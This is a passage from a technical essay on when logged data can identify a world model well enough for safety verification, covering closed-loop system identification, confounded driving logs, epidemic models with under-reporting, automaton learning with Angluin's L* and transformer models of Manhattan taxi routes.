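and the second coefficient gives b directly. But this works only if the vessel itself has no such memory. If its next temperature may also depend on x(t−1), with an unknown coefficient c, then a = 1.2, b = 1, c = 0 produces the same log as a = 0.95, b = 0.5, c = −0.1, and the second vessel is stable without its controller. The log cannot show which assumption about memory is right. Gustavsson and colleagues draw the general conclusion that, under a linear, noise-free and unchanging controller, nobody can test afterwards from the data whether the system was identifiable. The evidence has to come from how the experiment was run or from prior knowledge of the system.

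Feedback also makes the noise model more important. A controller responds to noise, so the inputs depend on past noise, and an error in the noise model can cause an error in the estimated effect of the inputs. According to lecture notes from Linköping University, the standard approach, which chooses the model with the smallest prediction errors, converges on the truth under feedback if the data are informative and the model class can describe both the true system and its noise.

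### Logs of expert drivers

A human driver is also a controller. If a driver always steers back towards the middle of the lane in proportion to the car's distance from it, the driving log has the same defect as the vessel's. A world model that fits the log can predict this person's driving almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the car responds to the steering wheel. The driver's habits are the behaviour policy, the rule that determined the actions in the recorded data. A safety proof for a new driving system needs counterfactual predictions about actions that would rarely or never occur under that policy.

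The remedies partly apply to driving logs. Drivers with different habits resemble a set of switching controllers, so their pooled log can be informative even when no single driver's log is. Small random steering corrections act as a test signal, but a good driver makes few of them, and s might be closer to 0.1 than to 1.

A nonlinear driving style helps less than nonlinear control did with the vessel. It helped there only because the model was assumed to be linear, so two gains gave two equations for the same a and b. A neural network can represent a different response to steering at every position on the road. If the driver always takes the same action in a given state, the log determines the dynamics only for that action, and predictions about other actions depend on how the network interpolates. A verifier could rely on those predictions only with a justified assumption about how quickly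 the dynamics can change as the action varies. Weak variation in actions also limits world models learned from video.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated driving. *BranchDrive* (2026) describes ReSim, a model that combines recorded expert driving with non-expert behaviour from a simulator to improve its predictions for hazardous or unusual manoeuvres. The simulated data supplies excitation, but only of the simulator. If all the examples of swerving come from the simulator, a proof about swerving depends on whether the simulator's tyres behave like real ones.

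### What the driver saw

So far the log has contained everything that influenced the controller, but a driving log may omit some of what the driver sees. Suppose half of all approaches to a certain bend are icy, and drivers brake early on 90% of the icy approaches and 10% of the dry ones. The log records the braking and any near miss, but not the ice.

| | Near misses on ice | Near misses on a dry road | Near misses in the log |
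|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes early | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Driver does not brake early | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |

Early braking halves the risk of a near miss on either surface. In the log, however, near misses are more than twice as common when the driver brakes early, because 90% of early braking happens on ice. A model trained on the log will correctly predict a near-miss rate of 9.1% when a human driver brakes early. But if an AI system brakes early on every approach, the rate is 5.5%, and if it never does, the rate is 11%. A planner that relied on the model would never brake early.

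More data cannot correct this. At a second bend that never freezes, early braking might really cause near misses in 9.1% of cases (perhaps because cars follow too closely) and late braking in 3.8%. If drivers there brake early half the time, the two bends produce statistically identical logs, even though early braking is the safer policy at the first bend and the more dangerous one at the second.

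*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to separate three kinds of question. The first rung is prediction from passive observation, such as how often near misses follow early braking. The second is intervention, such as how often near misses would follow if somebody made the car brake early. The third is what would have happened in a particular past episode under a different action. The paper cites a result by Bareinboim, Correa and others (2022), known as the causal hierarchy theorem, that information from lower rungs does not in general determine the answers on higher ones. The two bends are an example. Passive data can answer a question about interventions only when combined with causal assumptions.

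Zhang and colleagues state that, for a world model trained on driving logs, conditioning on an action gives the same prediction as intervening only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what the recorded history contains. At the icy bend, the action does carry extra information, because early braking is a sign of ice. If the log recorded the ice, comparing drives under the same ice conditions would show that early braking halves the risk.

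Without such an assumption, the log still yields bounds. Drivers braked early on half of the approaches and had near misses on 9.1% of those, which is 4.55% of all approaches. For the other half, the log doesn't show what early braking would have done. The near-miss rate under a policy of always braking early is therefore between 4.55%, if early braking would have prevented every near miss in the second half, and 54.55%, if it would have caused one every time. A cautious verifier can use the upper bound, which is valid but far too high to certify anything.

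Randomised actions avoid the problem, as coin tosses did for the heater. If a coin toss sometimes decides when the car brakes, comparing what happens after heads and after tails gives the true effect of braking. The vessel's test signal works the same way, even if an operator also adjusts the jacket in response to something the log omits. Hidden influences on the driver are a problem only if they also affect the outcome, so a driver who brakes early out of boredom provides useful excitation.

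Randomisation answers questions on the second rung, but accident investigators often ask questions on the third. Zhang and colleagues used the simulator CARLA, which can rerun the same scene with a different action, to test whether driving world models can answer these. They built 186 cases. In a typical case, a car emerges from a side street, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded over the next second if the test vehicle had accelerated instead. The other cars follow fixed scripts, so the emerging car still appears in the correct answer. The models received the earlier video and the new action, but not the recording of what actually happened next. Two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 means the event is missing from the prediction and 1 means the prediction reproduces it.

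These scores are low mainly because nothing in the earlier video showed that a car was coming. When Zhang and colleagues projected the recorded footage into the new camera position and let the same unmodified models fill in the rest, the averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Predictions from the history alone are suitable for a verifier that covers every plausible future, provided the actions are not confounded. However, they are unsuitable for checking whether a new policy would have avoided a recorded near miss, because the simulated replay may leave out the car that caused it.

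### Which errors matter under feedback

Feedback also changes how much a given modelling error matters. Take a system whose input u and output y satisfy dy/dt = −y + 100u, with time in seconds. Engineers write it as 100/(s + 1), where s now stands for differentiation with respect to time. A second system, 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), is the same except that the input first passes through two lags of 0.025 seconds each. If the input switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs climb to 100 and never differ by more than about 4.5. With a little measurement noise, the two recordings would look alike.

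With the simplest controller, u = r − y, where r is the target, the first system becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r and settles within a few hundredths of a second. The second oscillates about seven times a second, and its swings grow more than fourfold every second. At that frequency, the two lags delay the response by an additional quarter of a cycle, bringing the total delay to half a cycle. The controller therefore pushes in the wrong direction, and the response is just strong enough for each push to add to the swing.

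Systems that behave very differently without feedback can also behave almost identically with it. The systems 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1) differ only in the sign of one term, but the second is unstable. With a constant input of 1, the first output reaches 86 after two seconds and the second reaches 639. Under the same feedback they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which settle at 0.99 and 1.01 times the target at almost the same speed. They would be hard to tell apart from a log of normal operation. The difference is unimportant with that controller, but it matters if the controller fails, because deviations in the second system then grow 2.7-fold every second.

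The size of a prediction error in open loop is therefore a poor guide to safety in closed loop. Vinnicombe devised a distance between linear systems that takes feedback into account, a form of what control engineers call a gap metric. If P₁ and P₂ are the responses of two systems to a sine wave, written as complex numbers that record its size and delay, the distance is the largest value over all frequencies of

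|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)·(1 + |P₂|²))

unless the pair fails a further test related to stability, in which case it is 1. The denominator is large at frequencies where both systems respond strongly, because feedback suppresses differences there. Differences count most where the response is about as large as the input. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and Vinnicombe recommended values below 1/3 for reasonable robustness. It is 0.98 for the two systems that look alike in open loop and 0.02 for the two that look completely different. If a controller's stability margin in the model, measured on the same scale, is larger than the distance between the model and the real system, the controller stabilises the real system as well.

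Identification for control means choosing data and models with the later controller in mind. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) describes how the field first looked for single models suited to control design, then moved towards sets of possible models whose uncertainty is also shaped to suit it. The look-alike systems show why the choice of experiment matters too. A steady input mostly measures the slow response, which feedback will correct anyway. A sine wave of size 1 at seven cycles a second produces an output of size 2.3 in the first system and 1.0 in the second, so even a short test at that frequency can separate them. A proof about a new controller therefore requires a learned world model whose error is small at the frequencies where that controller is sensitive.

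### Exciting a system without endangering it

The remedies above all disturb the system, and safety limits how large the disturbance can be. Suppose the vessel must stay within 5 degrees of its intended temperature and the noise never exceeds 1 degree. With the test signal, x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·v(t) + w(t), so the temperature can deviate by up to 2·(1 + b·s) degrees, and s can be at most 1.5/b. An operator who knows only that b is at most 10 can use s = 0.15, while one who knows that b is 1 could use s = 1.5 and would need a hundredth of the data for the same accuracy. Because the experiment is meant to find b, the operator can start with a small signal and increase it as the bound on b improves.

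A better controller allows a stronger test signal. With a gain of −1.2, the vessel follows x(t+1) = b·v(t) + w(t), and for b = 1 the limit of 5 degrees allows s = 4. Estimating b to the same accuracy then takes about a seventh of the data needed with s = 1.5. Gustavsson and colleagues recommend first using feedback to reduce the output's variation as far as possible, then adding a test signal until the variation reaches its permitted limit. They found that, for a given limit on the output's variance, closed-loop experiments can be more accurate than any open-loop experiment. They note that finding the best controller requires already knowing the system, and suggest a self-tuning controller.

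Many plants already have a controller that their operators want to keep. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) presents a method that leaves the controller in place, adds a test signal and redesigns that signal as the parameter estimates improve, within limits on how much it may disturb the output.

Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) studied the problem for the cooling of Google's data centres in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*. Their method starts from one constant action that experts know to be safe, such as running the fans and the cooling water at high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. Least squares then gives an estimated model and a bound on its error. An algorithm looks for the largest ball of actions around the safe action such that any sequence of actions from the ball keeps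 the temperature within its limit in every model within the error bound. The system then tries random actions from the ball. The new data reduce the error bound, which allows a larger ball, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm has to check whole sequences because a safe step can lead to a state with no safe continuation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the monitored quantity must stay at or below 1, and an action takes two steps to affect it. After the first step the quantity is only 0.25, but it will reach 1.125 at the second step whatever the controller does next.

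The method was tested on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables and two inputs, fan speed and water flow. When the relative model error exceeded 2.15%, the safe ball shrank to the known safe action alone. Repeating one constant action provides no excitation, so the method assumes that a small ball around that action is known to be safe from the start. In a second experiment, the algorithm could build up to 14 overlapping balls, which gave more varied data. After 20,000 samples, equivalent to nearly seven days on one unit, the error was 0.0045 with many balls and 0.0075 with one. The algorithm has to use the proven bounds on these errors, which were 0.0224 and 0.0305, four to five times the actual values.

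The result falls short of a safety proof in two ways. First, the algorithm searches for a model and a sequence of actions that would break the limit, and accepts the ball as safe if it finds none, but the search could miss a violation. Lu and colleagues also derived a test that cannot miss one, but they preferred the search because the test was so conservative. Second, the experiments checked only that the expected temperature stayed within the limit, without a margin for noise.

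The method also requires a system that is stable on its own, like the simulated cooling unit, where disturbances die out under any constant action. The chemical vessel has no safe constant setting, because with a = 1.2 any deviation grows unless the jacket responds to it. For the vessel, an experimenter would have to start from a controller known to be safe and explore small changes around it.

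## An epidemic model whose parameters case counts cannot separate

Nobody can add a test signal to an epidemic, so modellers have to learn from the outbreak that occurred. Their standard model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into a susceptible fraction S, an infectious fraction I and a recovered, immune fraction R:

dS/dt = −β·S·I

dI/dt = β·S·I − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

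Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose health authorities learn of only a fraction k of the I infectious people, so the reported count is y = k·I.

If we multiply S and I by a number c and divide β and k by c, every term in the first two equations is multiplied by c, so the scaled S and I solve the equations with the new β. The reports stay the same, because (k/c)·(c·I) = k·I. R changes to keep the total fixed, but the reports don't depend on R. The data therefore cannot separate β from k, however long or accurate the record is.

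Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, proved that this is the only ambiguity when the recovery rate is known. They simulate a town where 30% of people are immune at the start, the authorities hear of 40% of infections, and R₀ is 1.9. By their conditions, a town with no prior immunity produces the same reports if R₀ is 1.33 and the authorities hear of 28%. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24% for this second town, but those values would make the reports grow more slowly.)

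| | Partly immune town | Fully susceptible town |
|---|---|---|
| Immune at the start | 30% | 0% |
| Share of infections reported | 40% | 28% |
| R₀ | 1.9 | 1.33 |
| Population with a reported infection by the end | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Population infected by the end | 32% | 45% |

The last two rows come from the standard final-size equation, 1 − z = e^(−R·z), where z is the share of susceptible people who eventually catch the disease and R is R₀ times the share susceptible at the start. R is 1.33 in both towns, which gives z ≈ 45%.

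### Eliminating the hidden states

Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, paid particular attention to compartmental models like this one. Such a model is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its parameters. One way to test this is to eliminate the hidden states from the model's equations, leaving only the reports and the parameters.

Let g be the growth rate of the reports, (dy/dt)/y. The fraction k cancels in this ratio, leaving

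g = β·S − γ

Differentiating gives dg/dt = −β·S·β·I. The hidden states can now go, because β·S equals g + γ and I equals y/k:

dg/dt = −(β/k)·y·(g + γ)

Dividing by −y shows that a plot of −(dg/dt)/y against g is a straight line with slope β/k and intercept γ·β/k. A perfect record of a whole outbreak therefore determines β/k and γ. These two numbers and the starting values of y and g determine all later reports, so the reports contain no further information. The model has five unknowns (S and I at the start, β, γ and k), but the reports determine only four numbers. *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020) also shows, by a similar elimination, that the data determine k·S, k·I, γ and β/k, but not k.

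They also apply an observability rank condition, which computers can check for models too large to solve by hand. It treats the parameters as states that never change. One writes y and its first four time derivatives as functions of the five unknowns, then computes the matrix of their partial derivatives. If the matrix is invertible, any small change in the unknowns alters the reports. Here its determinant is zero, because changing the unknowns along the scaling leaves y and its four derivatives the same. If k and the population size are known, the corresponding four-by-four matrix is invertible as long as someone is infectious.

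The rank condition rules out only nearby alternative parameter values. For a model with an added incubation stage, *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026) finds that the data determine the sum and the product of the incubation exit rate and the recovery rate. Rates of 0.2 and 0.5 have the same sum and product as 0.5 and 0.2, so a modeller can compute the two values without learning which one is the recovery rate.

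Adding a mechanism can also remove an ambiguity. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) shows that the model with y = k·I becomes identifiable if immunity wears off. Recovered people then return to the susceptible group, so the size of R, which could previously change to offset the scaling, now affects later reports.

### Limits that survive the ambiguity

If a limit on reported cases holds in one town, it also holds in the other and in every other model along the scaling. A limit on total infections may hold in some of these models and fail in others. For example, a requirement that the outbreak infect at most 40% of the population holds in the partly immune town but fails in the fully susceptible one.

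The verifier can still bound total infections. The susceptible share cannot exceed 100%, which rules out any k below 28% in this example. Since k cannot exceed 100% either, total infections lie between 12.6% and 45% of the population. A limit of 50% therefore holds in every model consistent with the case counts, even though R₀ could be anything from 1.33 to 4.75.

The conclusion about reported cases also has to hold under whatever action the verifier is examining. Halving everybody's contacts halves β in both towns and leaves their reports equal. But suppose a new variant evades the old immunity and is otherwise the same. An outbreak in the formerly immune town would then infect 77% of people and produce reports for 31%, while the other town would still report 12.6%, a difference that nobody could predict from the old case counts.

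### What early reports determine

Even if the authorities record every infection, so that k = 1, the parameters are hard to estimate early in an outbreak, because nearly everybody is still susceptible and cases grow at the rate β − γ. Rates of β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day give growth of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4. But the reproduction numbers are 3 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second, and the final-size equation gives eventual shares infected of about 94% and 58%. The early data lack the excitation needed to separate β from γ, because all the early points on the straight-line plot sit at g = 0.2, and one point does not determine a line.

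An outbreak that starts with one case per million takes about five weeks to reach one infectious person per thousand. By then the growth rate has fallen from 0.2 per day to 0.1995 in the model with the lower rates and to 0.198 in the model with the higher rates, a difference that day-to-day noise in the counts would easily hide. A 40% cut in contacts at that point would stop the outbreak only if the higher rates are right. Growth would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.04 per day with the higher rates and 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.08 per day with the lower ones.

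*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) measures how quickly estimates improve in simulated outbreaks with daily testing. It compares the probability assigned to each quantity's true value before and after the data are taken into account. By the time infections peaked, the data had typically made the true growth rate, peak size and peak date more than 20 times as probable. The reproduction number and the final size were almost as hard to learn as the individual parameters. Taking 40 observations before the peak instead of 10 helped little, because the difficulty comes from the outbreak's dynamics. Milder outbreaks were also harder to learn from, so measures that suppress an epidemic make its parameters harder to estimate, much as the chemical vessel's controller hid the vessel's instability.

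### A school, a city and a ship

Hamelin and colleagues fitted the model to two well-known outbreaks. One was an influenza outbreak in 1978 at an English boarding school with 763 pupils, which started from one case. Assuming that the 14 daily counts included every infectious pupil, they estimated β at 1.96 ± 0.07 per day and γ at 0.475 ± 0.041, with 95% confidence. These values give an R₀ of about 4.1.

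The other data set records weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06. Deaths per week were modeled as γ·I because nearly every infection was fatal. The population at risk was unknown, so R₀ was structurally unidentifiable. The recovery rate γ (here, in effect, a death rate) and the initial number of susceptible people were identifiable in principle, and the fitted curve looks good. But very different parameter values fit almost equally well, so the estimates were 3.7 ± 25.3 per week for the rate and 48,113 ± 593,794 for the number of susceptible people.

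The two cases differ mainly because the investigators knew how many pupils at the school were susceptible and infectious at the start. The record was longer in Bombay, but these initial numbers were not known there. Hamelin and colleagues note that if they had treated them as known, the intervals for the remaining parameters would have looked reasonable in Bombay too.

*Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026* (2026) modeled transmission among 149 people on the ship. It fixed the progression and recovery rates and used software to confirm that a perfect incidence curve would determine R₀. The actual data were eight weekly counts totaling 13 cases, which constrained R₀ only weakly.

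### Parameter combinations that data barely constrain

Biologists' models of cells have the same problem on a larger scale. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much the outputs change when the parameters change slightly in different combinations. They call combinations that change the outputs a lot stiff, and those that hardly change them sloppy. In the early epidemic, raising β alone is a stiff change because the case counts change quickly, while raising β and γ by the same amount is a sloppy one.

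All 17 models had a wide, roughly even spread of sensitivities, with no clear gap between important and unimportant parameter combinations. In 16 of them, the data would leave the sloppiest combination more than 1,000 times as uncertain as the stiffest. Gutenkunst and colleagues then assumed ideal data, with 100 measurements per parameter and 10% error in each. In most of the models, many parameters were still uncertain by more than 100%.

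Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that such models can still be useful. One model of growth signals in rat cells has 48 parameters, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points. No parameter was known to within a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The fit had constrained the stiff combinations on which those predictions depended. Measuring parameters one by one would have been less efficient, because matching one of the predictions would have required measuring all 24 relevant parameters to within 25%, and leaving out a single one could have made the prediction worthless. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to judge predictions rather than parameters.

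Others dispute how far this advice goes. *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (Hagen, White and Tidor, 2013) used simulated experiments on a model of the same signalling pathway to show that a well-chosen set can constrain the parameters. An earlier proposal had picked five experiments, from a pool of more than 160,000, that should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) tested that proposal with a more detailed, 70-parameter model standing in for reality. Fitting the 48-parameter model to the five experiments gave accurate parameters but worse predictions than before, because experiments designed to measure the sloppy combinations were also sensitive to details that the simpler model left out.

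A verifier mainly needs to know whether the safety specification depends on a sloppy combination of parameters. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, warn that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions outside the data used for fitting, where a new policy is likely to take the system. Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, give an example from a 2010 dengue outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Weekly case counts determined the reproduction number, which depends on the product of the mosquito-to-human and human-to-mosquito transmission rates. They did not determine each rate separately, so predictions about particular control measures could be wrong.

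Hidden states can be as uncertain as parameters. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) fitted a nine-compartment model to Italian data 500 times from different starting guesses. Forty of the fits had errors of at most 1.4%, but their estimates of the number of undetected infections varied widely. When Gallo and colleagues fitted a smaller model to simulated data, least squares overestimated the hidden infections and a Bayesian method with uniform priors underestimated them. Averaging over plausible parameter values therefore cannot replace checking every model consistent with the data.

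### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is a different kind of measurement. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a town of 10,000 and added a random survey of 1,000 people. When the survey measured immunity before the outbreak, the estimates of R₀ averaged 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the true value was 1.9. When it instead measured the reporting fraction at the peak, the standard deviation was 0.29, because the sample contained far fewer infectious people than immune ones. Both methods use the final number of reported cases, so they give an estimate only after the outbreak is over, and both assume that the reporting fraction never changes.

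An extra measurement helps only if it constrains the parameters that case counts cannot separate. In the dengue study, Kao and Eisenberg simulated perfect counts of larvae and adult mosquitoes in addition to human cases, and the transmission rates remained practically unidentifiable in a range of these scenarios. Separating them required measuring quantities such as mosquito life-cycle rates directly, in the laboratory and the field.

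Fixing a parameter at a value from the medical literature takes less work, but any error in that value carries over into the estimates of the others. If early cases grow by 0.2 per day and a modeller assumes that infections last ten days, the estimated R₀ is 3. If infections actually last eight days, R₀ is 2.6. A verifier should therefore carry the whole plausible range through the proof, though this may still leave R₀ uncertain. *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* notes that, even with known ranges for the incubation period, infectious period and death rate, there was no one-to-one relation between early growth and R₀.

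A modeller can also rewrite the equations in quantities that the data do determine. With s = k·S, y = k·I and q = β/k, the epidemic model becomes

ds/dt = −q·s·y

dy/dt = q·s·y − γ·y

and the unknown reporting fraction disappears. Kao and Eisenberg rescaled their dengue model in a similar way, after which the reporting rate and the population at risk appeared only as a product. The rewritten model is enough to verify a limit on reported cases. It cannot express a limit on total infections until somebody supplies a value or a bound for k.

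## Finite machines with rarely visited states: a combination lock and a city map

Keypads, board games and computer protocols jump between separate states and have no rates or coefficients to estimate. Data can leave such a system undetermined because the system never reached one of its states while the data was being collected. The standard model is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Each state also has an output, such as "open" or "closed".

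Take an electronic lock with k symbols and a code of length n. Every attempt starts with a reset, followed by n key presses, and after a wrong press the remaining presses have no effect. For k = 10 and n = 8, this automaton has ten states: one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 7, one for the open door, and one for a failed attempt. Suppose the door shields a radiation source and the safety specification requires the door to stay shut.

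A random attempt opens the door with probability k^(−n), which is one in 100 million. Suppose a second automaton has no open state, and the eighth correct digit leads to the failed state, just as a wrong digit would. The two automata produce different logs only if somebody enters the code. After a million random attempts, there is a 99% chance that nobody has entered it, in which case both automata fit the log perfectly. It takes about 300 million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the door open at least once, or more than 47 years at one attempt every five seconds. Each further digit adds one state to the automaton and multiplies the required data by ten.

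The specification holds under every policy in the second automaton, but in the first it holds only under policies that never enter the code. A person pressing keys at random is very unlikely to enter the code, but software that tries a thousand codes a second will find it within 28 hours.

Choosing the inputs hardly helps with this lock. An experimenter who tries the codes in order rules out one code with each failure, and needs 50 million attempts on average. If the lock clicked after every correct digit, the experimenter could find the digits one at a time, in at most 80 attempts. Random attempts would benefit much less from the clicks, because only one in 10^i gets the first i digits right. A million random attempts would probably reveal about six digits.

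### Experiments on a closed box

Edward Moore studied this situation in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). The experimenter can press buttons and read outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. The experimenter therefore needs outside knowledge, such as an upper limit on the number of states. Given that limit, a long enough experiment determines everything about the machine except the names of its states, provided that every state can be reached from every other and no two states behave identically. The necessary length can grow exponentially with the number of states because some machines work like the silent lock.

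Another approach is to prefer the smallest automaton that fits the data. Gold proved in 1978 that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. The smallest automaton may also be the wrong choice for safety purposes. If every attempt in the log failed, the smallest automaton has a single state and models a lock that never opens.

Kearns and Valiant (1989) let the learner return any efficient prediction program instead of requiring a small automaton. The learner receives random strings with the correct outputs, and its program only has to predict slightly better than guessing. They proved that even with this easier task, a fast general method would break the RSA cipher. In the proof, the strings encode encrypted messages, and the output is one bit of the original message. Anybody can produce such examples by encrypting messages with the public key. A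 method that learned from them to predict the output for a new string would be decrypting without the private key.

This barrier concerns computing time, not the amount of data. By a standard counting argument, 24,000 random attempts give 95% confidence that every ten-state automaton that fits them all will be wrong about at most 1% of further random attempts. But the automaton without the open state meets this 1% limit, since it is wrong about only one attempt in 100 million.

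### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, avoids these barriers by asking a teacher questions instead of learning from a fixed dataset. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) explains that the teacher must be able to answer two types of question. A membership question asks for the output after a particular string of inputs. An equivalence question presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails.

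A small example is a lock with two buttons, a and b, that is open whenever the last two presses were a and then b. (A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare works the same way with the four bits 0110.) L* begins with membership questions about no press, a single a and a single b. The lock is closed in all three cases, so the simplest hypothesis is a one-state automaton that never opens. L* submits this hypothesis in an equivalence question, and the teacher replies with the counterexample ab.

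L* now adds ab and its beginnings to a table and asks what happens after one more press. So far, "no press" and "a" have looked like the same state, since the door is closed in both. But pressing b opens the door after a and not after no press, so they must be different states. L* therefore adds a column for the effect of a further b:

| Presses so far | Open now? | Open after a further b? |
|---|---|---|
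| none | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| ab | yes | no |
| b | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aba | no | yes |
| abb | no | no |

The first three rows are all different, so L* treats them as three states. Each other row matches one of these and shows where a press leads. For example, pressing b at the start leads back to the starting state. As Kushwaha and Joshi explain in *Angluin's Algorithm*, a table needs a new column if the same press separates two strings with equal rows, and a new state if a press leads to a row that no known state has. This table needs no further repair, so L* submits the three-state automaton. The teacher confirms it, after two equivalence questions and eleven membership questions.

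The number of questions L* asks grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. For the silent eight-digit lock, the first equivalence question yields the code itself, and L* then needs at most a few thousand membership questions. Gold's result does not apply to L* because it concerns data that somebody else has selected, whereas L* chooses its own strings. Kearns and Valiant's result does not apply for the same reason. In their cipher example, a membership question amounts to asking the owner of the private key to decrypt a message of the learner's choice.

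Neither type of question is enough alone. With only membership questions, the silent lock again takes up to 100 million attempts. With only equivalence questions, no algorithm can learn all finite automata in polynomial time. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* starts from this result.

The equivalence question requires a teacher who already knows the true machine. This can be realistic when the machine is a program that an engineer can read, and Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* notes many applications of L* in system design and verification. But a verifier with such a teacher for the environment would not need to learn a world model. According to the overview *Model Learning*, the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's scheme. Without a teacher, engineers have to replace the equivalence question with tests.

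Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares equivalence questions with random sampling. A hypothesis that passes enough random tests is probably right about most strings drawn from the same source. For the silent lock, however, replacing just the first equivalence question takes about 370 million random attempts for an error tolerance of one in 100 million and 95% confidence. Systematic tests can settle the question completely if the engineer knows a limit on the number of states, but the number of tests grows by a factor of k for every state the true machine might have beyond those in the hypothesis.

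### A city map learned from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a neural network had learned an automaton from passive data. They trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learned to predict the next direction. The true automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state pairs the current intersection with a destination, so there are about 21 million states.

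Nearly 100% of the networks' predicted turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to show why this is weak evidence. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model that predicts the legal moves perfectly in every state must have recovered the automaton, but near-perfect predictions don't prove that it has nearly done so.

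Their own tests build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which says that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from one and not from the other. These continuations can be many moves long. (In the silent lock, seven correct digits and seven wrong ones look the same until the eighth press.)

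Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. They also tested how the networks coped with detours, by replacing some of their chosen turns with other legal ones:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
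|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases, so a user who never left the suggested route would have little reason to doubt the network. Yet replacing one turn in a hundred made almost a third of its routes invalid. Direct routes contain far fewer examples of how to recover from a wrong turn than random walks do. This shortage is another form of the excitation problem in the expert driving logs. The random-walk dataset was also the largest, with 91 million routes against 31 million and 2.9 million for the other two, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

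Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their drawing algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

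### Later tests of the taxi model

The 2024 experiment was an early result with networks modelled on GPT-2, and later work has improved on it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% random detours, a standard transformer trained this way produced valid routes in 85% of cases. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next direction, which encourages it to carry a compact summary of its situation from step to step. This raised the share of valid routes to 95% and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. The map reconstructed from this network still had a few errors, mostly local.

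Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely faithful map inside the random-walk network from the 2024 study. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activity so that it encoded a neighbouring intersection. At 94% of the intersections tested, the network then chose the right move for the false position in more than half of the trials.

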